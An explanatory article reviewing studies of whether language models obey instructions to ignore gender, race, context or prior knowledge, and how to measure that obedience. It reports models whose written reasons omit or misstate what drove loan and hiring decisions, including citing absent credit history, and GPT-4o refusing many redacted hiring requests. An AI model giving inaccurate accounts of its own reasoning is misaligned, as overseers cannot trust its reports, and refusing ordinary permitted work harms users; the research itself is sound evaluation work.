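# Telling a language model what to use and what to ignore, and whether it obeys

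## What does it mean to tell a model what to use and what to ignore?

People often tell a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which parts of a text to use and which to ignore. A bank employee might paste in a loan application that lists income, debts, credit score and gender, ask whether the bank should approve it, and add "ignore the applicant's gender". The employee wants the model to give the same recommendation it would have given if the application hadn't stated the gender, not just to avoid mentioning gender in its reply.

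People are bad at ignoring information when told to. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares the task to overcoming hindsight bias, where someone who has learned how an event turned out cannot recover what they would have guessed beforehand, even when an experimenter tells them to try. With a language model, anyone can delete the gender from the application and run the model again to get a blind baseline. A model that follows an instruction to ignore gender gives that same answer to the full application.

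Whether models follow these instructions matters wherever an organisation hands them decisions. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that about 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, and a person's gender still affects the ratings that models give. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) tested 18 models and found that ratings favoured women in 16 of them for credit and in 17 for hiring. A company that lets its staff search documents through a model wants answers from those documents, since what the model learned in training may be out of date. A customer-service department writes rules about refunds and expects the model to apply them to thousands of messages that no employee will read. Failures are easy to miss in all these settings because a reply that breaks the instruction can look just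 like one that follows it.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

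When the question calls for a yes or a no, only the difference between two logits matters:

logit("yes") − logit("no") = log [ P("yes") / P("no") ]

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. If "yes" scores 2 points above "no", the odds are e² to 1, or about 7 to 1 in favour of approval. If the gap shrinks to 1 point, the odds fall to about 2.7 to 1. "Yes" is the more likely answer in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at the final word would miss that something in the prompt has made approval less likely.

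The scores depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text. This produces a program that continues text well but often ignores requests. Developers therefore add fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a behaviour they want. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning in which each example pairs an instruction with a suitable response. Most developers then also train the model on people's preferences between pairs of responses. After this training, a prompt that contains "answer in French" makes French words score highly. Researchers still disagree about how general this skill is. *Focus on This, Not That!* (Lamb, Davies and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that some of the gains from instruction tuning come from learning surface patterns, such as the expected format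 of an answer.

Even after this training, a model receives its instructions as part of the same text as everything else. Many products have a system prompt, a text in which the operator sets out the model's role and rules, but as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the software places it in front of the user's words and the model conditions on the whole string. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged and affects only the context and the activations, the numbers that the model computes layer by layer as it processes the text. So "ignore the applicant's gender" and "the applicant is a woman" enter the same calculation. Unlike a spreadsheet filter, which can remove a column before any formula uses it, the instruction leaves the applicant's gender in the text. Whether the model obeys then depends on whether training has produced weights that cancel the effect of the statement about gender when the instruction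 is present.

Telling a model to ignore information can work quite differently from deleting it, and can even push the model's answers the wrong way. Christian and Mazor gave models 65 kinds of yes-or-no decision about people, such as loan approvals, in versions with and without race and gender. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, stating race and gender moved the answer by 1.34 logits on average from the answer without them, a factor of nearly 4 in the odds. When the prompt also told the model to ignore race and gender, the average distance rose to 2.49 logits, a factor of about 12. The larger GPT-4.1 also moved further away. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems.

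A model whose answers seem to ignore a piece of information may still represent it internally. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma-3-12B model on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or of white Americans. Approval rates matched, but the activations differed, and the average difference between the two groups grew through the layers almost to the end. The researchers measured this difference at the last position in the text, where information from the whole application gathers and the model produces its decision. Adding enlarged copies of the difference to the activations in the middle layers reversed nearly all decisions in one direction, but far fewer in the other. They conclude that the model suppresses the effect of race on its answers without removing race from its calculations.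 That may be good enough for the bank employee, whose request concerns the decision, but it is a weaker guarantee than deleting the information.

### Four kinds of request

The loan instruction is a request to ignore a feature. A feature is any property of the input that could affect the answer, such as a person's gender, a text's genre or the topic of a sentence. A focus instruction is a request to base the answer on a named feature, as in "judge this essay only by its argument". A user can also combine the two, as in "look at the argument and ignore the spelling". The model obeys if its answer depends on what the user allowed and not on anything the user ruled out.

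Other requests tell the model whether to answer from the context, which is the text supplied in the prompt, or from memory, which is what it learned in training. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, put the false sentence "The capital of France is London" into a prompt, followed by either "Only listen to the context" or "Ignore the context", and then asked for the capital of France. A model that obeys answers London after the first instruction and Paris after the second. Users need both kinds of answer, sometimes within one conversation. Someone reading a newspaper opinion piece may first ask for its main argument, which should come from the article, and then for criticisms of that argument, which should draw on the model's memory.

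A conditional rule has the form "if P then A, otherwise B", where P is the condition and A and B are the branches. In *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026), the model must output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise, so it has to test the condition and then select the matching word. A shop might use the rule "if the customer mentions a refund, send the refund form; otherwise answer the question". Commercial prompts contain many such rules, which set safety limits, choose between software tools or encode company policy. The system prompt of Claude Opus 4, which Jurafsky and Martin reproduce in part, includes one about formatting bullet points. One good reply is poor evidence that a model follows a conditional rule, because a model that sends the refund form to every customer would also handle refund requests correctly.

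A user can also ask a model not to mention something, or not to think about it. "Do not mention our competitor" restricts the words of the reply, and a simple text search can check most of it. "Do not think about our competitor" is about the processing behind the reply, which the user cannot see. Christian and Mazor tried the second kind of request. They showed a model the full case, then a version without race and gender, and told it to "imagine that you never saw" the first one. Users easily mistake a ban on mentioning something for a ban on using it. A model told not to mention an applicant's gender can comply in its refusal letter even if gender decided the case. A model can also ignore gender in its decision and still mention it, if only to note that it played no part.

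### Core and spurious features

A core feature determines the right answer, while a spurious feature only tends to accompany it. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a simple program to sort sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. It learned to treat "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" as signs of praise, but also "Spielberg", because many reviews of Steven Spielberg's films are favourable. The reviewer's opinion is the core feature because it determines whether the review is positive, and the director's name is a spurious one. If Spielberg made a bad film, the program might classify its negative reviews as positive.

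Wang and Culotta separate core features from spurious ones by asking whether the right label would change if another word stood in the same place. They match a favourable sentence about a film working smoothly under Spielberg's direction with a similar one about a director called Kevin, and the label stays positive. In another pair, replacing "refreshing" with "rare" changes the label from positive to negative. For Lamb and colleagues, a core feature predicts the right answer everywhere, while a spurious feature's link to the answer may weaken or reverse outside the training set. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding spurious patterns automatically, attributes them to biases in how people collected or labelled the data, not to the task itself.

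Spurious features differ from forbidden ones. A bank, for example, may have to disregard gender even if gender predicted repayment in its records. A feature can also be core for one question and irrelevant to another. The name "Spielberg" is decisive for sorting movie reviews by director but useless for judging their tone.

It can also be unclear what counts as part of a feature. An application with the gender field left blank may still indicate gender through a first name, a pronoun or the name of a women's college. Agarwal and colleagues tested neighbourhood data as a stand-in for race, using 8,373 real mortgage applications from mostly non-white or Asian-concentrated neighbourhoods. They showed each application to four small open models twice, once as filed and once with the figures for neighbourhood income and minority population taken from a mostly white area of similar relative income.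 The applicant's own finances stayed the same, and no prompt stated the applicant's race. Three of the four models rejected the original version significantly more often. It is debatable whether an instruction to "ignore race" would cover the neighbourhood figures. Anyone who wants a blind baseline has to settle that question first, because the answer determines what to delete.

### Obeying, being right and sounding compliant

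A model follows such an instruction faithfully if it gives the answer it would give using only the permitted features. A single reply seldom shows which features the answer depends on, so people often judge three more visible qualities instead.

Obeying an instruction about what to use is different from answering correctly. Suppose a user says "go only by the director's name" and supplies a scathing review of a Spielberg film. Lamb and colleagues, who train models to focus and ignore on request, would treat "positive" as the obedient label, although the review is plainly negative. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) includes a similar test in which the model must answer from a document that contradicts established facts. Obedience can also sharply lower a model's accuracy score. In *MisleadQA* (2026), models received passages that did not apply to the question. Without special instructions, they picked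 the correct answer 57% of the time. When told to answer only from applicable text and otherwise abstain, they picked it 7% of the time and abstained, as instructed, 78% of the time. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model obeyed. If a document states that Paris is the capital of France and the model answers "Paris", the answer could have come from the document or from what the model learned in training.

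Disobedience is harder to detect when a model explains its decision in terms of income and debt but something else decided the outcome. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for influences on loan and hiring decisions that the models' written reasoning left out. In hiring, it detected a bias in favour of women in five of seven models. Agarwal and colleagues found that stated reasons can get worse while decisions improve. They told models to use only the applicant's finances and to let nothing about the neighbourhood influence the decision or the reasons for it. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the average gap in refusal rates between the two versions of the applications fell from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points. But among applications it refused in both versions, the model now blamed credit history more often in the minority-neighbourhood version in 10 of the 15 combinations of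 state and ethnic group. The applications contained no credit history. With the same instruction, the refusal gap grew slightly for Qwen2.5-7B, another of the four models.

These results may understate what instructions can do. The models were small, and the researchers put the prompts in a format that three of the four had not seen in instruction tuning, which may have weakened the instruction's effect. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, also used real mortgage data and found that simple wording changes did reduce racial disparities.

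A smaller disparity is evidence that a model treats groups more consistently, but it doesn't show that the model obeyed the instruction. A model that refuses every loan treats men and women identically, yet it disobeys "ignore gender" if it would have approved some of the applications with the gender deleted. Christian and Mazor found a milder version of this problem. Their instructions to set race and gender aside mostly reduced the average differences between groups, though Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's preference for women did not shrink under "ignore" and if anything grew. The same instruction also made both models more likely to say "yes" than they were at the blind baseline, so their individual decisions moved away from what a blind model would have decided.

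An inconsistent answer is equally weak evidence of disobedience, because most systems choose their words partly at random. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) had recent OpenAI models draw up hiring shortlists. Changing the candidates' demographic details altered GPT-6 Luna's shortlists about as much as rerunning the same prompt, and GPT-6.1 Sol's even less. A woman who drops off a shortlist when her gender is shown might have dropped off anyway, and only repeated runs with and without her gender can show whether it made the difference.

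## How can one tell whether the model obeyed?

One answer reveals little about whether a model obeyed, even if repeated runs produce the same answer, because models that obey an instruction and models that disregard it often give the same reply. In an example from Lamb and colleagues, a man and a woman are present at an engineer's job interview, and the model must say which of them asked a technical question. Suppose the user adds "ignore gender". If the man asked it in the text, a model that relies on the text and a model that relies on the stereotype both answer "the man". They give different answers only if the woman asked. Even then, a model that guessed between the two people would be right half the time. A useful test therefore needs many texts in which the permitted and forbidden features point to different answers, and the researcher has to know in advance what an obedient model would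 answer.

### Focus labels and predictivity

Lamb and colleagues use a target answer that changes with the instruction, which they call the focus label. Besides the core feature, each text contains a spurious feature that the researchers have tied to its own answer.

- The focus label is the right answer if the user gives no focus instruction, asks the model to focus on the core feature, or asks it to ignore the spurious one.
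- The focus label is the answer tied to the spurious feature if the user asks the model to focus on that feature.

Focus accuracy is the share of texts on which the model gives the focus label:

focus accuracy = (answers that match the focus label) / (all answers)

In one test, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The texts come from three genres (government, fiction and travel), and each genre is tied to one of the three answers. Suppose travel is tied to "contradicts", but in one travel text the first sentence implies the second. The focus label is "implies" if the user says "ignore the genre" and "contradicts" if the user says "focus on the genre".

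The strength of such a tie is the genre's predictivity, the probability that the right answer is the one tied to the genre:

predictivity = P(right answer = answer tied to the genre | genre)

The term "predictivity" comes from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), where it means how well a feature indicates the target output. Predictivity is a property of the data. The paper points to cases in which a network relied on the less predictive of two features, so a researcher can't tell from the data alone which feature a model uses.

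Lamb and colleagues set predictivity at 1/3 in training, so that with three possible answers the genre gives no clue to the right one. Their test sets use values of 1/3, 0.9 and 0.1 because a single value could be misleading. Suppose a model ignores every focus instruction and always judges the sentences correctly. When the user says "focus on the genre", it gives the focus label only where the right answer happens to be the one tied to the genre. Its focus accuracy therefore equals the predictivity, falling from 90% to 33% to 10% across the test sets. A researcher who used only the texts with a predictivity of 0.9 would think the model obedient. Comparison models trained without focus instructions showed this kind of decline on genres that were new to them. A further test set, also with a predictivity of 0.9, ties each genre to a different answer to expose models that keep applying the old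 ties when they should be judging the sentences.

Focus accuracy depends on a model's skill as well as its obedience. Under "ignore the genre", the focus label is the right answer, so a model that is bad at judging sentences scores badly even if genre has no effect on it. A model that never used genre can score well even if the instruction has no effect on it. Under "focus on the genre", the model also has to know which answer goes with which genre. Even the models that Lamb and colleagues trained to focus scored poorly on new genres under this instruction, because they had no way to learn which answers went with those genres.

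### Pair accuracy

Minder and colleagues give the model the same text and question twice, with opposite instructions, and count the item only if both answers are right. For N items:

pair accuracy = (1/N) × Σ [answer under "only listen to the context" = context answer] × [answer under "ignore the context" = memory answer]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, so an item adds 1 to the sum only when the model gets both versions right.

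Suppose a researcher tests 100 such items, which makes 200 prompts, on a model that always follows the context. It answers all 100 "only listen to the context" prompts correctly and all 100 "ignore the context" prompts wrongly. Its pair accuracy is 0%, but its accuracy on single prompts is 50%, which could be mistaken for partial obedience. A model that always answers from memory gets the same two scores. A model that picks one of the two answers at random gets about 50% of single prompts and about 25% of pairs right. A model that is right 90% of the time under each instruction can have a pair accuracy anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how many of its mistakes fall on the same items.

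The two prompts in a pair differ only in the instruction, and Minder and colleagues always take the model's top-scoring word, so any difference between the answers must come from the instruction. The method works only if the context contradicts what the model learned in training. If the context correctly named Paris as the capital of France, a model that ignored both instructions would pass. Pairing would not have fixed the genre test with a predictivity of 0.9 either. The model that always judges the sentences would get 90% of pairs right, because both instructions call for the same answer on 90% of the texts.

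A failed pair doesn't always mean disobedience. In some items, the context gives a number a new value, such as 5 = 9, and the question asks for (5 + 1)/2. The answer from memory is 3 and the answer from the context is 5. A model that uses the new value but makes an arithmetic mistake fails the pair, as does one that ignores the context. Looking at the accuracy under each instruction separately helps, because a model that ignores the instructions does well under one and badly under the other.

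### Distance from the blind baseline

Neither measure works for the bank employee from the previous section, because there may be no agreed right answer to a loan application, and no bank would want to test the opposite instruction, "decide only by gender". The blind baseline avoids both problems by using the model's own answer to a blind version of the prompt as the target. Christian and Mazor wrote each of their scenarios as a template and filled in two genders and four races to make 520 prompts. The blind versions used "they" for the person. The researchers scored every answer as the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no".

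From such scores a researcher can calculate two quantities:

distance from blind = average of | score with gender and instruction − blind score |

gender gap = average score for men − average score for women

The vertical bars drop the sign of each difference, so a shift towards "yes" counts as much as an equal shift towards "no". The following invented example shows how much the two quantities can differ.

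| | Blind score | Men, "ignore gender" | Women, "ignore gender" | Gender gap | Distance from blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application A | +1 | +4 | +4 | 0 | 3 |
| Application B | −1 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 3 |

Every answer is 3 logits from the blind one, a factor of about 20 in the odds, but an auditor who looked only at the gender gap would find nothing wrong. For application A, the probability of "yes" rises from 73% to 98%, and the decision stays the same. For application B, it rises from 27% to 88%, so the bank now approves a loan that the model would probably have refused without the gender. The distance alone doesn't show whether a decision changed, so it is worth counting the changed decisions too.

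The average gap can also be zero when a model is biased, for example if it favours men by 2 logits in one scenario and women by 2 logits in another. Christian and Mazor argue that such biases don't cancel out, because each decision affects a different person. The distance alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't show whether the changes favour one group. It would also be 3 if the model had raised every man's score by 3 and lowered every woman's by 3, a far worse result than the one in the table. Christian and Mazor therefore report both the gap and the distance. They estimate the gaps with a regression that predicts each score from the blind score, race and gender, which shows how many logits a group gains or loses after accounting for the merits of the case.

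The comparison is only fair if the versions of a scenario are otherwise identical. Christian and Mazor took their scenarios from DiscrimEval, a 2023 dataset by Tamkin and colleagues. A language model had written the variants, and when Christian and Mazor grouped prompts that should have differed only in race, 91% of the groups contained other differences too. Some versions of a scenario about joining the army described a 60-year-old as "young" and others as "elderly", depending on race and gender. A model that preferred the "young" recruit might have been responding to that word. Templates remove this problem because a program changes only the race, the gender and any grammar that depends on them.

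### Ruling out the effect of wording

Even a clean template changes some words, and models can react to changes in wording that have nothing to do with the forbidden feature. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. These similar rates give no reason to think that gender mattered more than any other edit, though the first rate alone could look like evidence of bias.

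Running the same prompt repeatedly doesn't solve this problem, because it measures only the randomness in the model's choice of words. In another medical dataset, Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than repeated runs did, but in 12 of those 14 it had no clearly larger effect than a paraphrase. They recommend calculating an excess for each prompt:

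excess = (change in answer after the edit of interest) − (change in answer after a paraphrase)

The feature matters beyond its wording if editing it reliably changes answers more, on average, than paraphrasing does. The paraphrase should alter about the same share of tokens as the edit, because heavier rewriting changes more answers. On one question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of rewritten tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

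Yang and colleagues also applied this test to DiscrimEval, using two Llama models. Stating a person's race, gender or age shifted the score by up to 1 logit, but none of the 14 demographic comparisons clearly exceeded the effect of a paraphrase. This doesn't show that the models were unbiased. A paraphrase can slightly change the meaning of a text, which makes the test stricter, and Christian and Mazor used other models and cleaner prompts. Still, the result means a distance from the blind baseline is hard to interpret without knowing how much a harmless edit would have changed the answer.

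Random effects of wording distort group gaps less than absolute distances. They push some scores up and others down, so they tend to cancel in an average gap, but absolute distances can't cancel. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a man to a woman lowered the score for "professor" by about half a logit on average. It changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, so counting changed answers would have almost missed a consistent bias.

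The instruction also adds words to the prompt. In Christian and Mazor's experiment, the ordinary prompt ended by asking for a "yes" or a "no", while the "ignore" prompt first told the model, in capitals, to IGNORE all gender and race information. For the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they also wrote the opening of the model's answer, and the "ignore" version of that opening mentioned gender and race as well. For GPT-4.1 they used a fixed system prompt instead, but the instruction in the user's message still differed. The blind baseline contained neither the personal details nor the instruction, so when an answer differed from the blind one, either the details or the instruction could have caused it.

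A simple control can separate the two: add the same instruction to the blind prompt. The total shift then splits into two parts.

score(full + instruction) − score(blind) =
[score(full + instruction) − score(blind + instruction)] + [score(blind + instruction) − score(blind)]

The left-hand bracket measures how much gender still affects the answer while the instruction is in place. The right-hand bracket measures how the instruction changes the answer when there is no gender to ignore. In the invented example, if the blind applications also score +4 and +2 once the prompt says "ignore gender", the wording of the instruction explains the whole shift. If they stay at +1 and −1, the shift depends on the gender being in the text, perhaps because the model overcorrects for both men and women. Christian and Mazor don't report this control, so we can't tell from their distances which explanation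 is right.

If the instruction's wording causes the shift, the model hasn't used gender, and another phrasing might solve the problem. But the bank would still approve loans that the model would otherwise have refused, so the instruction has failed at its purpose even though gender has no effect. The control isn't perfect, because "ignore gender" is an odd thing to add to a text that doesn't mention gender, and may itself introduce gender as a factor. A further run with an instruction to ignore something trivial, such as the application's file number, would show how much of the shift comes from being told to ignore anything at all.

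### When the information cannot be deleted

A researcher can create a blind baseline by deleting a gender from a prompt, but cannot delete a fact that the model learned in training. This is a problem for companies that use language models to simulate survey respondents, some of whom should never have heard of the product. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked around this by pairing real items with made-up ones, such as the supplement "psyllium husk" with "Psyllyer humb". They discarded every made-up name that any of the tested models claimed to recognise, which left 178 pairs. They told five models from OpenAI and Google to answer as a person who had never heard of the item, and to rate it from 1 to 7. If the models could set their knowledge aside, the two items in a pair should get similar ratings.

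Real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their twins on average, and the difference was positive in all five models. For items with a bad record, the average difference was close to zero, but its direction depended on the question. When the question was directly about safety, as with household chemicals and food additives, the models rated the real items 0.36 points below their twins. When the question was less direct, such as one about buying from a company, they rated the real items 0.44 points above their twins. Lee and colleagues chose this grouping after seeing the overall result, so the pattern needs confirmation.

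The twins are a weaker baseline than a true deletion, because a real name may sound more like a real product, and the experiment can't separate that impression from knowledge of the product. The effect is also modest compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between items with good and bad records when the models played an expert who was free to use everything they had learned. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with what the personas said. Lee and colleagues told two of the models that the persona had never heard of a real item, then asked whether the persona knew it. In 96 questions to each model, the persona never said yes.

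### Why the model's own word is weak evidence

A model instructed to ignore gender is likely to produce the sentence "I did not consider gender" whether or not gender changed its decision. The only way to check the claim is to compare that decision with the one the model makes when the gender is removed.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, made this comparison for suggestions from users. They asked eleven leading models a question along with a suggested answer, and told them to end by naming any outside information they had relied on. Then they asked the same question four times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once in the four reruns. They counted it as having no influence if the model had not adopted it, or gave that answer in at least three of the reruns.

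Nine of the eleven models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two acknowledged more, but also credited suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini named the user's suggestion in 71% of the cases where it mattered and in 65% of those where it didn't. Zhou and colleagues summarise such results as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions acknowledged + share of other suggestions not credited)

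GPT-5 mini scores ½ × (0.71 + 0.35) = 0.53, barely better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. No model scored above 0.66. Special training raised the scores of four smaller models to between 0.85 and 0.90, so a model's account of itself can have some value. But a user can't assume that an ordinary model has had such training.

Longer explanations have the same weakness. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Among the pairs where the decision changed, its written reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as acceptable in the other. The paper's method would be less suited to checking an "ignore"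 instruction. It counts a remark that religion was "not a factor" as a mention of religion, and it drops any feature that the model mentions often, so it could miss a model that regularly and falsely denied using religion.

Neither of these experiments told the models to ignore anything. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, March 2026) tested whether telling a model to ignore something could make its reports about itself more reliable. Szeider gave Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 a task that was impossible because the system rejected every submission with a new error message. At each step, the model rated its own state from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress"). Szeider treats these ratings purely as outputs and does not claim that the models feel anything.

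The models could also use a tool described as clearing their "internal caches" and returning them to a neutral state. The tool had no effect on the task, but the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points after using it. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect on all four models. Szeider then added an instruction to base the ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding, and to treat the tool's language as "cosmetic". Since no submission ever succeeded, a model that obeyed had no reason to lower its rating after using the tool.

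The instruction failed to remove the effect in two of the four models. Gemini's ratings still fell by an estimated 2.41 points, compared with 1.52 without the instruction, and Grok's by 1.12, compared with 1.38. Neither change was statistically significant, and one unusual run inflated the Gemini figure. The other two models don't provide evidence of obedience, because Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison. The experiment was small, with ten runs per model, and no run combined the instruction with the neutral tool. That omission matters most for Grok, whose ratings fell by 0.57 points after the neutral tool without the instruction.

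Szeider offers two explanations. The models may have produced ratings that fitted the tool's description while nothing else about their processing changed. Or the description may have changed their internal state, much as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, and the ratings may have accurately reflected that change. His experiment doesn't show which is right, but under either explanation the ratings improved while the task went as badly as before.

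## Can a model keep race, gender or the user's opinion out of a decision?

The first results for decisions about people were hopeful. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on yes-or-no decisions such as whether to award someone a scholarship. They varied the person's race, gender and age, and found that several sentences added to the prompt brought the differences between groups close to zero. One of these told the model to decide "as though no protected characteristics had been revealed". The decisions still correlated strongly with those made without the added sentences.

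A correlation can be strong even when every score has risen, and the original decisions were made with race and gender in view, so matching them isn't the goal. Later work instead compared the answers with the blind baseline, and found that similar instructions can narrow the gaps without making the answers match that baseline.

### Smaller gaps, different decisions

Christian and Mazor built 520 prompts from the 2023 scenarios and gave them to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, first with no special instruction. They then added each of three instructions: not to discriminate by race or gender ("Don't discriminate"), to ignore all information about race and gender ("Ignore"), and to say what the model would have decided without knowing the person's race or gender ("If you didn't know"). The table gives the average distance from the blind baseline in logits. Its last row covers a further test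 described below.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "If you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved both models further from their blind answers. GPT-4.1's odds of saying "yes" differed from its blind odds by a factor of about 47 with no instruction and about 10,000 under "if you didn't know". That question also made both models much more likely to say "yes", particularly when their blind answer was "no". The GPT-4.1 figures are rougher than Qwen's because the researchers sometimes had to estimate the score for "yes" or "no" when it fell outside the 20 most likely tokens, the only ones OpenAI's interface reveals.

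The gaps between groups mostly shrank, but both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions. In some scenarios the bias changed direction. GPT-4.1 originally favoured men for a scholarship by 0.67 logits, but favoured women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender. In the same scenario, Qwen slightly favoured women at first, but favoured men by 1.19 logits when the prompt told it not to discriminate.

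The distance may have grown because the models couldn't work out what the case would look like without race and gender. To test this, Christian and Mazor showed a model the full scenario, asked it to rewrite the text without race or gender, and inserted a correct rewrite as though the model had produced it. They then told the model to answer from the rewrite alone. Race and gender no longer had a statistically significant effect on either model's answers, but those answers were still much further from the blind ones than the answers given with no instruction at all. The two models erred in opposite directions, GPT-4.1 towards "yes" and Qwen towards "no". The long exchange before the question may have caused some of this, because the blind model had seen only a short prompt.

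### Hiring and admissions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias instructions still work when a hiring prompt includes realistic detail. They gave models real CVs from the IT sector, changed the candidate's name to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In a simple prompt, these instructions kept the race and gender gaps in interview rates close to zero.

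The researchers then added details an employer would include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, an open model. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever such gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that those phrases don't explain the direction.

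Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap. The gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10%, although that test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected nearly everyone. So an employer who tested an instruction on one version of a prompt would have learned little about how it worked in the next. Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have helped either, since Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, without mentioning race or gender in its reasoning.

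Karvonen and Marks had more success with the open models when they edited the activations directly. They found the direction in which activations differ between, say, typically Black and typically white names, and moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all their tests. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have.

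With very small models, an instruction can make the bias worse. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on invented applications to universities and jobs. They combined each set of qualifications with Asian, Black, Latino and white names and compared the four decisions, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0:

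bias score = 100 × average standard deviation of the four decisions

The score is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if each applicant gets in under two of the names and is rejected under the other two. Gemma scored 13.5 on university admissions. Adding an instruction not to discriminate raised its score to 19.6, and adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised it further to 23.1. In the hiring task, each instruction raised the score from 8.6 to over 20.

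Some instructions brought the score to zero, but only because the model then made the same decision for every applicant. Gemma rejected everyone when told that the university didn't support affirmative action. Llama accepted everyone when told that it was "very important" for demographic characteristics not to influence the decision. Both models are tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of what a leading model would do.

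General appeals to fairness have a mixed record too. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports tests of Llama 2, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from a 2024 thesis. Given identical CVs, the models were generally more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, but most offered them lower pay. The researchers tried asking the models for reasons, and tried telling them that the company valued diversity, equity and inclusion and wanted fair evaluations. Neither reduced bias consistently. Asking for reasons also cut the share of candidates hired by 15% to 40%, depending on the prompt and on how the CV indicated gender. No prompt told the models to ignore gender, so the study is better evidence about vague requests for fairness than about the instruction the bank employee would use.

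*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling models to ignore gender removes their bias. The researchers converted 60 CVs to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B scored the candidates from 1 to 10. CVs with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The advantage fell only to 0.14 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. It shrank somewhat in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini but grew in Llama, and the advantage remained statistically significant in all five models.

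Removing the name worked much better, eliminating nearly all of the advantage in the four models that the researchers could analyse. They had to leave out GPT-4o because it refused 42% of the requests once a placeholder replaced the name, a problem that anyone who automates redaction could also face.

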